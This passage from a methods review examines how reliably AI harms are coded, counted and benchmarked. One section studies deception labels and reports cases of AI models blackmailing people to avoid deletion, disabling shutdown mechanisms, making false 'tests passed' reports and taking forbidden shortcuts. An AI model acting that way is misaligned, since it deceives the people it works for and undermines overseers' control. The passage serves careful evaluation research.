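Two members of Jiao and colleagues' team independently coded a random 150 of the 1,331 incidents before discussing them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode (the main cause). Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for a flag that marks a plausible worst case when the harm can't be confirmed from reports. Jiao and colleagues call agreement on harm acceptable and treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional. The convention they cite reserves firm conclusions for values above 0.80, so the findings on harm are tentative too.

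Coders disagreed mostly about whether an incident violated a social norm or a rule, and whether a use was improper or malicious. Norm violations were the most common failure mode, with 398 incidents, and there were another 227 rule violations, so the ranking of individual causes could change if coders drew the line between norms and rules elsewhere.

A finding about broader categories is probably more reliable. Jiao and colleagues group the failure modes into four families, and each of the two difficult boundaries lies within a family. For example, an incident recoded from a norm violation to a rule violation still counts among the 779 failures of deployment and oversight, which outnumber the 196 technical failures. Agreement on the four families might therefore be higher than 0.67, although the paper doesn't report it.

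The boundaries between harm categories are also unclear. The codebook lists Amazon's Alexa telling a child to touch an electrical outlet as an example of psychological harm, but an AI toy telling a child to touch electrical components as an example of physical harm. A coder following these examples could justify either category for a similar incident.

Results from other studies vary with the question and the material.

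| Study | What people coded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Harm, failure mode, worst-case flag | Alpha 0.73, alpha 0.67, kappa 0.58 |
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) | How organizations responded to incidents | Kappa 0.76 overall, 0.17 for the weakest subcategory |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) | Four root causes of service failures | Kappa 0.89 |
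| Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Details of AI security incidents | Jaccard index 0.71 |

The engineers who coded service failures agreed closely, probably largely because they had only four broad causes to choose from, such as infrastructure and operational failures, and had refined their rules on a pilot sample. Their agreement was measured on 31 incidents, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.00. An overall figure isn't enough for a researcher interested in one subcategory. In the study of responses, the subcategory for safeguards against conflicts of interest had a kappa of 0.17.

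Bieringer and colleagues let coders attach several tags to an incident and therefore measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags two coders share divided by the number of different tags they used between them. If one coder chooses "injury" and "privacy" and the other chooses "injury" and "property", the index is 1/3. The index does not correct for chance agreement. In their pilot, three of the taxonomy's creators tagged five incidents, and the index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. The coders disagreed most on fields about harm. Two of the three had much less background in classifying harm, so Bieringer and colleagues conclude that coders need guidelines. Five incidents are too few to show whether guidelines would be enough.

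### Missing facts

Better definitions can't settle some disagreements. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to an editor from facts that are unattainable. A company may know which version of a model was running but keep it private. If it never logged the conversation, or someone deleted the log, nobody can recover what the chatbot said. It may also be impossible to know whether the harm would have happened without the AI, however much evidence survives.

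In 112 of the child-related incidents (8.4%), the reports didn't support any category of harm to an individual. Jiao and colleagues left the category blank and excluded those incidents from the counts of individual harm. That is better than making coders guess, because matching guesses would raise agreement without adding any knowledge.

To find out why coders disagree about an incident's cause, a team can ask them two questions in turn: "Do the reports establish the cause?" and, only if the answer is yes, "What was it?" Disagreement on the first question is about how much evidence is enough, and disagreement on the second is about the categories. The team can also give both coders further documents, such as a court filing. If the coders then agree, the problem was probably missing facts, but if they still disagree, the definition needs work.

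Missing facts can also bias the results by excluding incidents. Jiao and colleagues included an event only if the report had enough detail to code both a harm and a failure mode. Journalists can see that a school let an unsuitable chatbot talk to pupils, but they can rarely see a flaw in the training data. Part of the large gap between deployment failures and technical failures may therefore exist because outsiders can observe deployment failures more easily, and perfect agreement between coders would not remove that bias.

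### Why severity and likelihood are harder

Severity ratings use ordered levels, and coders who agree on what happened can still choose different levels. Severity combines several things, and one coder may give most weight to the number of people affected, another to how badly the worst-off person suffered, and a third to whether anyone can undo the damage. They would rank a leak of a million voice recordings and a single broken arm differently even with complete information. Written rules can fix the weights, but the rating still depends on facts such as the number of victims, which Sidhu and colleagues note may be hard to establish when someone first reports an incident.

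These judgments can have legal effects. Under the EU AI Act, companies must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days and any other serious incident within 15 days. A company that is unsure whether a disruption is irreversible doesn't know which deadline applies.

The most severe incidents are also rare, so an ordinary reliability sample contains too few to show much about whether coders agree on them. If 1% of incidents belong at the top level, a random sample of 150 will contain one or two on average. A high coefficient for the whole scale would mostly show that coders agree about minor and moderate cases. The child-related data have the same problem with rare types of harm. Only two of the 1,331 incidents have "human rights" as the harm to an individual, and a random sample of 150 has a 79% chance of including neither.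 A team that wants to test the top of a severity scale has to deliberately add extreme cases to the sample.

Ratings become more speculative when they concern harm that hasn't happened. For the worst-case flag, which had the lowest coefficient in Jiao and colleagues' study, coders have to imagine how an event might have turned out. Two coders who read the same article about the student with the chips might rate it differently if one pictures the police firing at the student and the other pictures a quick apology.

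Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) explain in *LITMUS* why judging likelihood differs from recording what happened in an incident. Whether unfair discrimination "is a risk" for a car's voice-command system depends partly on which harms people choose to consider, so it doesn't have a true answer in the same sense as whether police handcuffed a student. Two equally informed experts can therefore disagree about the risk without either being mistaken.

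Searching for published evidence can miss real risks. Tirupathi and colleagues built software that looks for published support for a claimed risk. They gave it a neutral description of a system that predicts house prices, based on a real case in which the property company Zillow closed a division after inaccurate predictions. The software found papers describing accurate prediction models and reported that the evidence contradicted the risk. A new kind of failure may have no literature at all, so a lack of published evidence is a poor guide to how likely the failure is.

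Numerical forecasts of a clearly defined event are easier to check. If a team gives a 10% chance to each of 100 events, about ten should happen. Checking forecasts of rare events takes far more data. To show with 95% confidence that a failure has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance per system per year, a team would need about 3,000 system-years without a failure, and the systems would have to stay much the same throughout. For a new type of AI, a "very unlikely" rating is therefore mostly expert opinion.

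### Rating one item or comparing two

Researchers can show coders two incidents and ask which is worse, instead of asking how severe each one is. Comparisons remove differences in strictness between coders, because someone who calls everything "critical" may still put incidents in the same order as someone who rarely uses the label.

In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked a dataset of images, requests and chatbot responses labelled on five levels from safe to unsafe. They had people compare 1,500 pairs of items and, for each pair, choose the riskier one or call them equal.

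| Pair | Equally risky | Same order as the levels | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level | 67.6% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| One level apart | 22.4% | 61.8% | 15.8% |
| Two or more levels apart | 14.0% | 80.2% | 5.8% |

The levels carry information, since people rarely reversed the order of items far apart. But in about a third of the same-level pairs, people saw a difference that the five levels didn't capture. Three people judged 500 pairs each, which suggests that each pair had a single rater. If so, the results don't show how often two people would agree on a comparison.

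The levels for requests and responses also don't measure severity directly. Wang and colleagues derived them from the verdicts of three AI judges, with unanimous verdicts at the two ends and disagreements in between. A plain insult that all three judges call unsafe may therefore rank above a vague question about something deadly that splits them. Because no person rated the items on the five-level scale, the study can't show that comparing items is more reliable than rating them directly. Testing that would require the same people to use both methods on the same items.

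Comparing two items isn't always easier than rating one, especially when the two are close. The BeaverTails raters, for example, agreed much less often on which of two answers was more harmless than on whether a single answer was safe.

Researchers can turn many comparisons into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each incident a severity score $s$:

$$P(A \text{ judged worse than } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}$$

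If 80% of coders consider A worse than B, their scores differ by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. If B's score exceeds C's by the same amount, the model predicts that 94% will consider A worse than C, so coders don't need to compare every pair. There are 885,115 pairs among 1,331 incidents, but ten comparisons per incident would take only 6,655 judgments.

However, the scores are only relative. If every incident in the set were minor, one would still rank highest. To identify critical incidents, a team has to include reference incidents whose severity it has already settled, and choosing them takes the same kind of judgment as rating incidents directly. A team that uses a single scale also assumes that its coders share an idea of severity. If half of them care most about the number of victims and half about the worst injury, the scores will average two different rankings.

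### What a count of incidents can support

People disagree about which records belong in a count even with a precise definition. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) asked small groups to decide whether records matched a specific question. The average kappa between pairs of people was 0.56 for injuries or damage involving self-driving vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm.

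Suppose two coders screen 100 records for AI incidents. Both accept the same 50, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects, which gives a kappa of 0.58. Each coder reports 60 incidents, but they agree on only 50, and at least one of them accepts 70. Publishing the range 50 to 70 would be much more informative than publishing 60, because the range shows how far the count depends on the disputed records.

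Duplicates can distort incident counts even more. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm and found eight matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of a lawsuit can appear as a new event.

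Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a lower bound on harm, since many incidents never reach the news. A count is a valid lower bound only if each record describes a real and separate case, and not all of the 77 raw records did. The cleaned count of three is a much safer minimum, but it gives almost no indication of the total. Mengesha and colleagues estimated from usage figures published by OpenAI and others that chatbots gave inadequate responses in about 4 million US conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. Their question covered inadequate responses as well as physical harm, and the news rarely reports inadequate responses.

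Misclassification affects counts by category. For *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson had three AI models sort 6,639 incidents, mostly software security flaws, into 20 categories. The share of labels that were right ranged from 93% in the best categories to 13% in the worst. A corrected count needs that share (the precision) and the share of true cases that the models found (the recall):

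$$\text{estimated true count} = \text{labelled count} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

With 100 labelled incidents and 13% precision, the corrected count is 26 if recall is 50% and 130 if recall is 10%. Only low recall raises the count. Low precision lowers it, although Lambros and Wilson write that low precision leads to large upward corrections. They had no precision checks for the 342 incidents from news-based records of AI harm, so the corrected counts for those incidents rest largely on assumptions.

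Comparing types of harm is risky even after such corrections, because some types are much more likely to make the news. Jiao and colleagues found 316 incidents of sexualization and far fewer of emotional dependence on AI. They warn against concluding that sexualization is more common, since dependence develops slowly and in private and rarely leads to a reported event.

Trends are somewhat safer to interpret if the sources, definitions and coders stay the same, because a constant bias affects both years being compared. Even then, a rising count may only mean that more people use the technology. US regulators recorded 537 crashes of self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven more than tripled, so the rate fell from about nine crashes per million miles to about five.

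## Whether the definition covers the risk

Two coders can agree on every incident while using a definition that leaves out half the risk. Content validity is the extent to which a definition, and the items a team labels under it, cover the whole risk and nothing else. To check it, the team has to compare the definition with the risk itself, preferably before labelling starts.

### How to check a definition

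*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful example, a small benchmark for how often chatbots respond badly to teenagers with mental-health problems.

1. **State the concept.** The team writes down who might suffer what harm, and from what. Yu and colleagues covered only teenagers in the United States, because mental-health risks vary with age and region. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, recommend also stating what the definition excludes.
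2. **List its parts.** These include the kinds of problem, such as self-injury, and the ways a teenager might reveal them. Yu and colleagues' prompts cover teenagers who describe a problem openly, hint at it, present it as role-play or reveal it over several messages.
3. **Map items to parts.** The team assigns every item to a part of the definition and counts the items in each.
4. **Ask outsiders.** Clinicians and teenagers who had no hand in the definition check whether anything is missing or doesn't belong.
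5. **Look for gaps.** The team searches for parts without items, items that fit no part, and real cases that the definition would miss.

The mapping can expose a weakness that an overall score hides. Suppose 180 of 200 prompts describe the problem openly and 20 only hint at it. If a chatbot responds badly to 2% of the open prompts and 30% of the hints, its overall failure rate is 4.8%. But if teenagers hint half the time, the rate in ordinary use would be 16%. Bean and colleagues recommend reporting the two parts separately, which would make the weakness obvious.

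For the outside check, the psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a simple measure in 1975. If $n_e$ of $N$ experts call a part essential, then

$$\text{content validity ratio} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

A part that gets nine of ten expert votes has a ratio of 0.8, and one that gets five has a ratio of 0. A low ratio is a reason to drop a part. High ratios don't show that the list is complete, because the experts vote only on the parts already listed. They should therefore write their own lists before they see the team's.

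### What two reviews of benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks define what they measure, but only about 41% have a widely accepted definition. Benchmarks of alignment (whether models behave as people intend) often measure contested concepts such as harmlessness. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks.

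| Finding | Share of benchmarks | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78% | Bean and colleagues |
| Give evidence that the score measures it | 53% | Bean and colleagues |
| Base definitions or measures on an established framework or standard | 38% | Yu and colleagues |
| State their blind spots | 34% | Yu and colleagues |
| Test only risks known in advance | 81% | Yu and colleagues |
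| Use single-turn exchanges | 68% | Yu and colleagues |
| Reduce safety to pass or fail | 79% | Yu and colleagues |

These figures are approximate. When two of Bean and colleagues' experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their mean kappa was only 0.52, and Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative. A contested definition can also still be good, since no definition of harmlessness would satisfy everyone. Few benchmarks state what they leave out, which is harder to excuse, because a list of exclusions takes little work and stops readers from assuming that a score covers everything.

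### A harmful request or a harmful answer

A definition has to specify what the label applies to, such as the request or the answer, because either one is sometimes harmful without the other.

| | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless request** | A user asks for a bread recipe and gets one | A user asks for a safe dose of painkillers and gets a fatal one |
| **Harmful request** | A user asks how to poison someone and gets a refusal | A user asks how to poison someone and gets a method |

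If a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and gives harmful answers to the rest, the unsafe share is 100% when the requests are labeled and 20% when the answers are. A single label for the request and answer together, as in BeaverTails, doesn't show which of the two is harmful. A benchmark made up only of harmful requests can't include a harmless request that gets a harmful answer, such as a fatal dose, though Yu and colleagues cite evidence that some harmless requests do get harmful answers.

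Raters may confuse the harmfulness of the prompt with that of the output even when the instructions are clear. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) studied how 637 people rated 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. The instructions told raters to prioritize the image, but many judged the prompt as well. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." A rater who can give only one answer can't record both judgments. Asking about the prompt and the output separately, as WildGuard's instructions do, avoids this problem.

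### Reasons that the categories miss

Wang and colleagues' raters scored each image's harmfulness and chose reasons from a list that included stereotypes, sexual content and violence. They also wrote 5,372 optional comments, many of which gave reasons that weren't on the list. Words for fear appeared 233 times. Nearly half of these uses were about violent images, but the next largest group was about images that raters had marked as not harmful. Distorted faces and missing limbs disturbed some raters, and others objected that an image didn't match its prompt.

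One image shows a sleeping man covered in red. Twenty-eight raters chose "violent" and four chose "not harmful". The prompt had asked for red paint, but several raters commented that anyone who hadn't read it would see blood. The right label therefore depends on whether the definition assumes a viewer who knows the prompt.

The definition also has to specify who might be harmed. On a scale from 0 to 4, White raters gave an average of 0.70 for harm to themselves and 1.04 for harm to others, while Black raters gave 1.09 and 1.23. If the instructions only ask whether an image is harmful, each rater has to choose whose harm to consider. Raters agreed more about harm to others (0.66 on the study's agreement measure) than about harm to themselves (0.57), although Wang and colleagues describe the opposite result.

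The comments show which reasons exist but not how common they are, because raters commented on only 17% of the images they saw and a third of the raters never commented. Not every reason belongs in a definition of safety. If distorted faces counted as unsafe, an image generator that draws faces badly would look more dangerous than one that produces convincing propaganda. For a children's app, though, a frightening face might well count as a harm. The team has to decide which reasons count and write that down. Including an "other harm" option with a comment box in a trial round is an easy way to find out which reasons to consider.

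Raters may also label only one risk when a picture shows two. They tended to give nudity more weight than stereotypes, so a sexualized picture of a secretary might get only a "sexual" label. Wang and colleagues suggest asking for a primary and a secondary label.

### What a pass/fail label leaves out

With a pass/fail label, an insult and a working recipe for poison count as equal failures. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

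The reason matters because the weights can determine which model looks safer. Yu and colleagues' benchmark for teenagers has levels from 0 to 3, which experts weighted at 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

| | Failures | Severity with the experts' weights | Severity with evenly spaced weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, ten failures at level 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Model B, two failures at level 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

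Model B looks safer by the number of failures and by the evenly spaced weights, but more dangerous by the experts' weights. Adding severity to a label therefore requires a judgment about how many mild harms equal a severe one. A pass/fail label already implies such a judgment, because it counts all harms equally.

Yu and colleagues propose measuring risk as severity times likelihood, as safety engineers do. To estimate likelihood, they multiply the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how often people make such requests. The table applies their formula to Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from one benchmark and request rates from a collection of real conversations.

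| Category | Refused | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

Exposure can thus differ greatly even when refusal rates look similar. (The last two results differ from the published ones, which don't follow from the paper's formula.) The estimates assume that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, which may be worded quite differently.

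Multiplying by use also makes the score measure total harm rather than harm per conversation. Yu and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm to teenagers in conversations about suicide attempts is about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5. Both models fell below the quality standard 12.5% of the time. The gap comes from assumed platform shares of 59% for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. Per conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated harm is about a third lower than Claude Sonnet 5's. A health authority deciding where to act first needs the total, but a school choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation.

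### Five definitions of harmful language

*Harmful Language Datasets* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a different definition would make raters more consistent. Crowdworkers labelled online comments as harmful or not under one of five terms: toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful, or any of these. Only the term and its definition changed, while the examples in the instructions stayed the same. Korre and colleagues ran each version five times with new comments.

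Agreement was low and varied from run to run. "Toxic" and the catch-all term gave the steadiest results, but alpha stayed below 0.5 for both. Comments from a hate speech dataset got more consistent labels when raters judged them for toxicity than for hate. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the wording, because the comments changed between runs and the raters may have as well. The definitions were also only a sentence or two long, like the short one that didn't help in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

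Even if one definition had produced much better agreement, it could still have been the wrong one. The definition of "abusive" includes profanity, so it covers friendly swearing. The definition of "hate" requires a targeted group, so it can leave out a death threat against one person. The catch-all term covers both, but a count based on it can't show whether a website has a problem with swearing or with threats. A team has to choose a definition based on what it wants to prevent, and then work on agreement.

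### Narrow tests for narrow claims

Benchmark developers can reply that no test covers everything. A test of whether a model gives out working instructions for nerve agents doesn't need questions about fraud, and adding them would make the result harder to interpret. This reply is sound as long as developers claim no more than the test covers. Bean and colleagues' advice to state the scope and exclusions supports this reply, and Yu and colleagues likewise say that a jailbreak benchmark is more useful if it openly excludes manipulation over several turns.

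Even a narrow test has to cover its subject. If all the questions about nerve agents are direct requests in English, the test supports a claim only about direct requests in English. The claim often becomes broader when people report the result outside the paper. A developer may report "98% safe" when the model only refused 98% of a fixed list of requests. Putting the scope in the name of the score, for example "refusal of direct requests for chemical weapons", makes such overstatement harder.

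### Labels that attribute intent

Suppose a coding agent reports that all tests passed when two of them failed. A rater can check that the report is false, but to call it deceptive, the rater also has to know why the agent made it. The agent may have intended to deceive, misread the log, or repeated a phrase that usually ends such reports, and the transcript could be the same in all three cases.

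*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Researchers usually define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what developers or users want. Both definitions refer to beliefs and goals, which no rater can observe.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when enthusiastic researchers read too much into the animals' signs. They make four objections:

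- Much of the evidence is anecdotal. In a famous case, GPT-4 posed as a blind person to get a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. Reports often omit that a researcher had suggested the hiring service and operated the website for the model.
- Many studies lack control conditions. One study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although they could simply be bad moves.
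- The theory is unclear. If researchers tell a model to reach a goal at all costs and then tell it to shut down, it can't obey both instructions. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a model that wavers between two desserts after conflicting instructions, which nobody would call dangerous.
- The language assumes what the study should prove. Words such as "pretending" imply that the model has a true identity behind the act.

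They do not conclude that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future models. They also reject the argument that the danger justifies accepting weak evidence, because doing so would bias the science. Their reasoning is persuasive for labels but less so for precautions. A developer can restrict a model because there is a 10% chance that it is scheming, without recording that it schemed.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why even careful raters would struggle to label deception. Some deception is a reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without any plan, and a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may be no more strategic. In other cases the model may be playing a part. One prompt in the honesty benchmark MASK casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks it about a possible security breach. Gemini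 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and then assured the president that all was well. MASK would mark the reply as dishonest, but it reads like fiction. Finally, a prompt can change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept to that identity so firmly that calling its answer a lie seems wrong.

Labelling false statements instead of deception helps only partly, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. The model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) is better evidence of deception. Smith and colleagues consider labels based on this reasoning to be sound for current models when it plainly states an intention to deceive. But a dataset built this way would label any deception not stated in the reasoning as honest.

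Some researchers widen the label to avoid the problem. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X and found 698 "scheming-related" incidents that scored at least 5 out of 9 on their scale. The term includes misaligned behaviour that nobody concealed, and anything else that might help people understand scheming. The figure of 698 is therefore not a count of scheming cases, although a reader who sees only the paper's title could easily think it is.

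Other papers narrow the label to what raters can see. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) defines deception in software work by observable features of the response, without inferring intent. Its judge model agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.85 for active deception and 0.91 for passive deception. This is good agreement on the narrow definition, but most readers will take "deception" to mean intent, which the labels don't record. A plainer name, such as "false or misleading report", would fit them better.

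### Evidence beyond the transcript

Smith and colleagues hold that a model has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behaviour. On this view, a label of intent implies predictions about how the model would behave in other situations, which researchers can create to test those predictions. The table shows what they could look for with the coding agent.

| Evidence | Why it suggests intent | What else could explain it |
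|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning contains a plan to hide the failed tests | It gives a purpose for the false report | Role-play, or reasoning text that didn't drive the report |
| The false report disappears when the user has already seen the log | The behaviour depends on what the user knows | A learned response to the mention of a log |
| The agent works around the failed tests while reporting success | Its actions fit the truth and contradict its report | A summary written without reference to the earlier steps |
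| The agent deletes the log only after a false report | A simple mistake gives no reason to hide anything | A routine clean-up that happened to follow |

Such experiments have often revealed harmless explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 forum post, lists ten cases. In one, in 86% of runs, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed a sentence that told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals. In another case, models disabled a shutdown mechanism, but stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that shutdown had priority over the task.

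Clearer instructions remove confusion, but they also forbid the behaviour more firmly, so a model that had knowingly disobeyed might stop as well. A blackmail rate of 18% is also still high. The experiment shows that the sentence contributed to the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the remaining cases were innocent.

No single experiment can settle a question about motive, because there is no reference label to check the answer against. *Model Incrimination* therefore looks for independent experiments that support the same answer. It takes hypotheses from the model's written reasoning and tests them by changing the environment. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) takes a similar approach to unexpected behaviour in general. Its software writes an explanation of the behaviour, but however convincing that explanation is, the evaluation labels come only from what the model does after edits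 to the prompt.

The forum post applies this method to Kimi K2 Thinking, which had to fix many existing errors before committing a small change to a software project. In 13% of runs it broke its instructions and worked around the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors, as the researchers had predicted it would if it was avoiding work. When asked whether someone else in that position should fix the errors, it never advised leaving them, so it probably hadn't misunderstood the task. When allowed to choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after a workaround than after honest work.

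The post concludes that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment, which it defines as knowingly going against the user's intent. It adds that the model may have recognized the test or found the choice of review confusing. A dataset could safely label these runs "forbidden shortcut". A separate field for intent would need the option "undetermined", because labelers who had to choose between "deliberate" and "innocent" would record a conclusion that the evidence does not support.

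## Testing whether scores measure the risk they name

Even when a definition covers the whole risk, the scores may reflect something else, such as a model's general ability or the format of the questions. To check, researchers compare the scores with other scores and, ideally, with real-world harm. Unreliable scores can't correlate strongly with anything, so researchers need to know how reliable the scores are before interpreting the comparison.

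### How reliability limits validity

Random error weakens correlations. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

$$r_{XY} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_X \, r_Y}$$

Here $r_{XY}$ is the observed correlation between a measure and a criterion (whatever researchers compare the measure with), $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation they would find without random error, and $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the reliabilities of the measure and the criterion. Because neither $r_{\text{true}}$ nor $r_Y$ can exceed 1, the observed correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{r_X}$, except by chance in a small sample.

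In Jafari and colleagues' study, psychiatrists rated how likely a chatbot's reply was to cause harm, and a single psychiatrist's scores had a reliability of about 0.16. The scores' correlation with actual harm can be no higher than the square root of their reliability, which is 0.40 for one psychiatrist. Averaging three psychiatrists' scores raises the reliability to 0.37 and the limit to 0.60. An unreliable record of actual harm would lower the limit, to 0.28 for one psychiatrist if the record's reliability were only 0.50.

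The formula assumes that errors in the measure and the criterion are independent. If the same tired person produces both in one sitting, fatigue affects both, and they may correlate above the ceiling without either being more accurate.

High reliability makes it possible for two sets of scores to correlate strongly, but doesn't show that they do. In Narayanan's study of news summaries, the crowdworkers' and experts' average coherence scores were reliable enough to correlate at up to 0.81, but their actual correlation was at most 0.07.

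The kind of reliability measured also has to suit how the score is used. A benchmark used to rank models needs to rank them the same way when the questions change, and agreement among raters doesn't show whether it does. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The combined safety score had a reliability of 0.251, which puts the ceiling on its validity at 0.50. But the 95% interval for the reliability is 0.000 to 0.879, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 0 to 0.94. Gringras sensibly concludes that a single score like this shouldn't decide whether a developer releases a model.

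### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. For AI safety, the traits can be types of harm and the methods can be benchmarks. In the made-up example below, benchmarks A and B each give every model separate scores for fraud and privacy. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the rest are correlations across models.

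| | Fraud, A | Privacy, A | Fraud, B | Privacy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, A | (0.90) | | | |
| Privacy, A | 0.50 | (0.85) | | |
| Fraud, B | 0.75 | 0.30 | (0.90) | |
| Privacy, B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | (0.85) |

The convergent test compares scores for the same harm across benchmarks. The correlations are 0.75 for fraud and 0.70 for privacy, so A and B give similar results about which models are safer on each. The discriminant test is whether these correlations are higher than those between different harms. They are higher, since fraud and privacy correlate at 0.50 within A, 0.45 within B and 0.30 across the two.

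The gap between 0.50 and 0.30 is a method effect. Fraud and privacy scores from the same benchmark correlate more strongly than the harms themselves would explain, perhaps because the same judge model produced both. A small method effect is normal. But A's privacy score would mostly reflect something specific to A if it correlated at 0.80 with A's fraud score and at only 0.30 with B's privacy score.

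### Swapping prompts and scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the two parts of a benchmark that can produce such a method effect, its prompts and its scorer. They took five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies and ran every set of prompts with every scorer, which gave 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models: four ordinary chat models, three altered to stop them refusing, and six adapted for purposes such as finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answer, so differences between scorers can't come from differences in the responses.

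The JailbreakBench scorer marks a response unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details, while the ForbiddenQuestions scorer marks almost any answer unsafe, which is how it reached the 97% mentioned earlier.

A model's unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 0.155 across scorers when the prompts were fixed, compared with 0.099 across prompts when the scorer was fixed. These spreads are too small to include the extreme ForbiddenQuestions scorer, so it doesn't explain why changing the scorer had the larger effect. However, the scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

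They also found that the JailbreakBench scorer gave the steadiest results across sets of prompts, which they attribute to its strict rule. Part of that steadiness may arise because a scorer that rarely marks anything unsafe has little room to vary. A scorer that never marked anything unsafe would give the same result on every set of prompts, but it would be useless for measuring risk.

Other studies differ on how much safety scores depend on the scorer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributed 43.8% of the variance in safety ratings on AILuminate, an industry benchmark, to the choice of judge model, and another 16.7% to judges differing over particular responses. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that the model under test explained more of the variance than the judge did. Both findings can hold because the shares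 depend on how much the tested models differ. *When No Benchmark Exists* included models with their safety behaviour removed, and the testing setup accounted for a larger share of the variance when the analysis left out the contrast between those and ordinary models. The choice of scorer therefore matters most when someone is comparing two similar chatbots.

The rankings in the crossed experiment show the same pattern. Gemma 2, the safest model, ranked among the three safest under every combination that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared, and two of the altered models always ranked among the four least safe. A model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 places.

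### Which harms pass the test

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then applied Campbell and Fiske's test to ten types of harm. For each type, they measured how closely different benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models, and compared this with how strongly scores for that harm correlated with scores for other harms in the same benchmark.

| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
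|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

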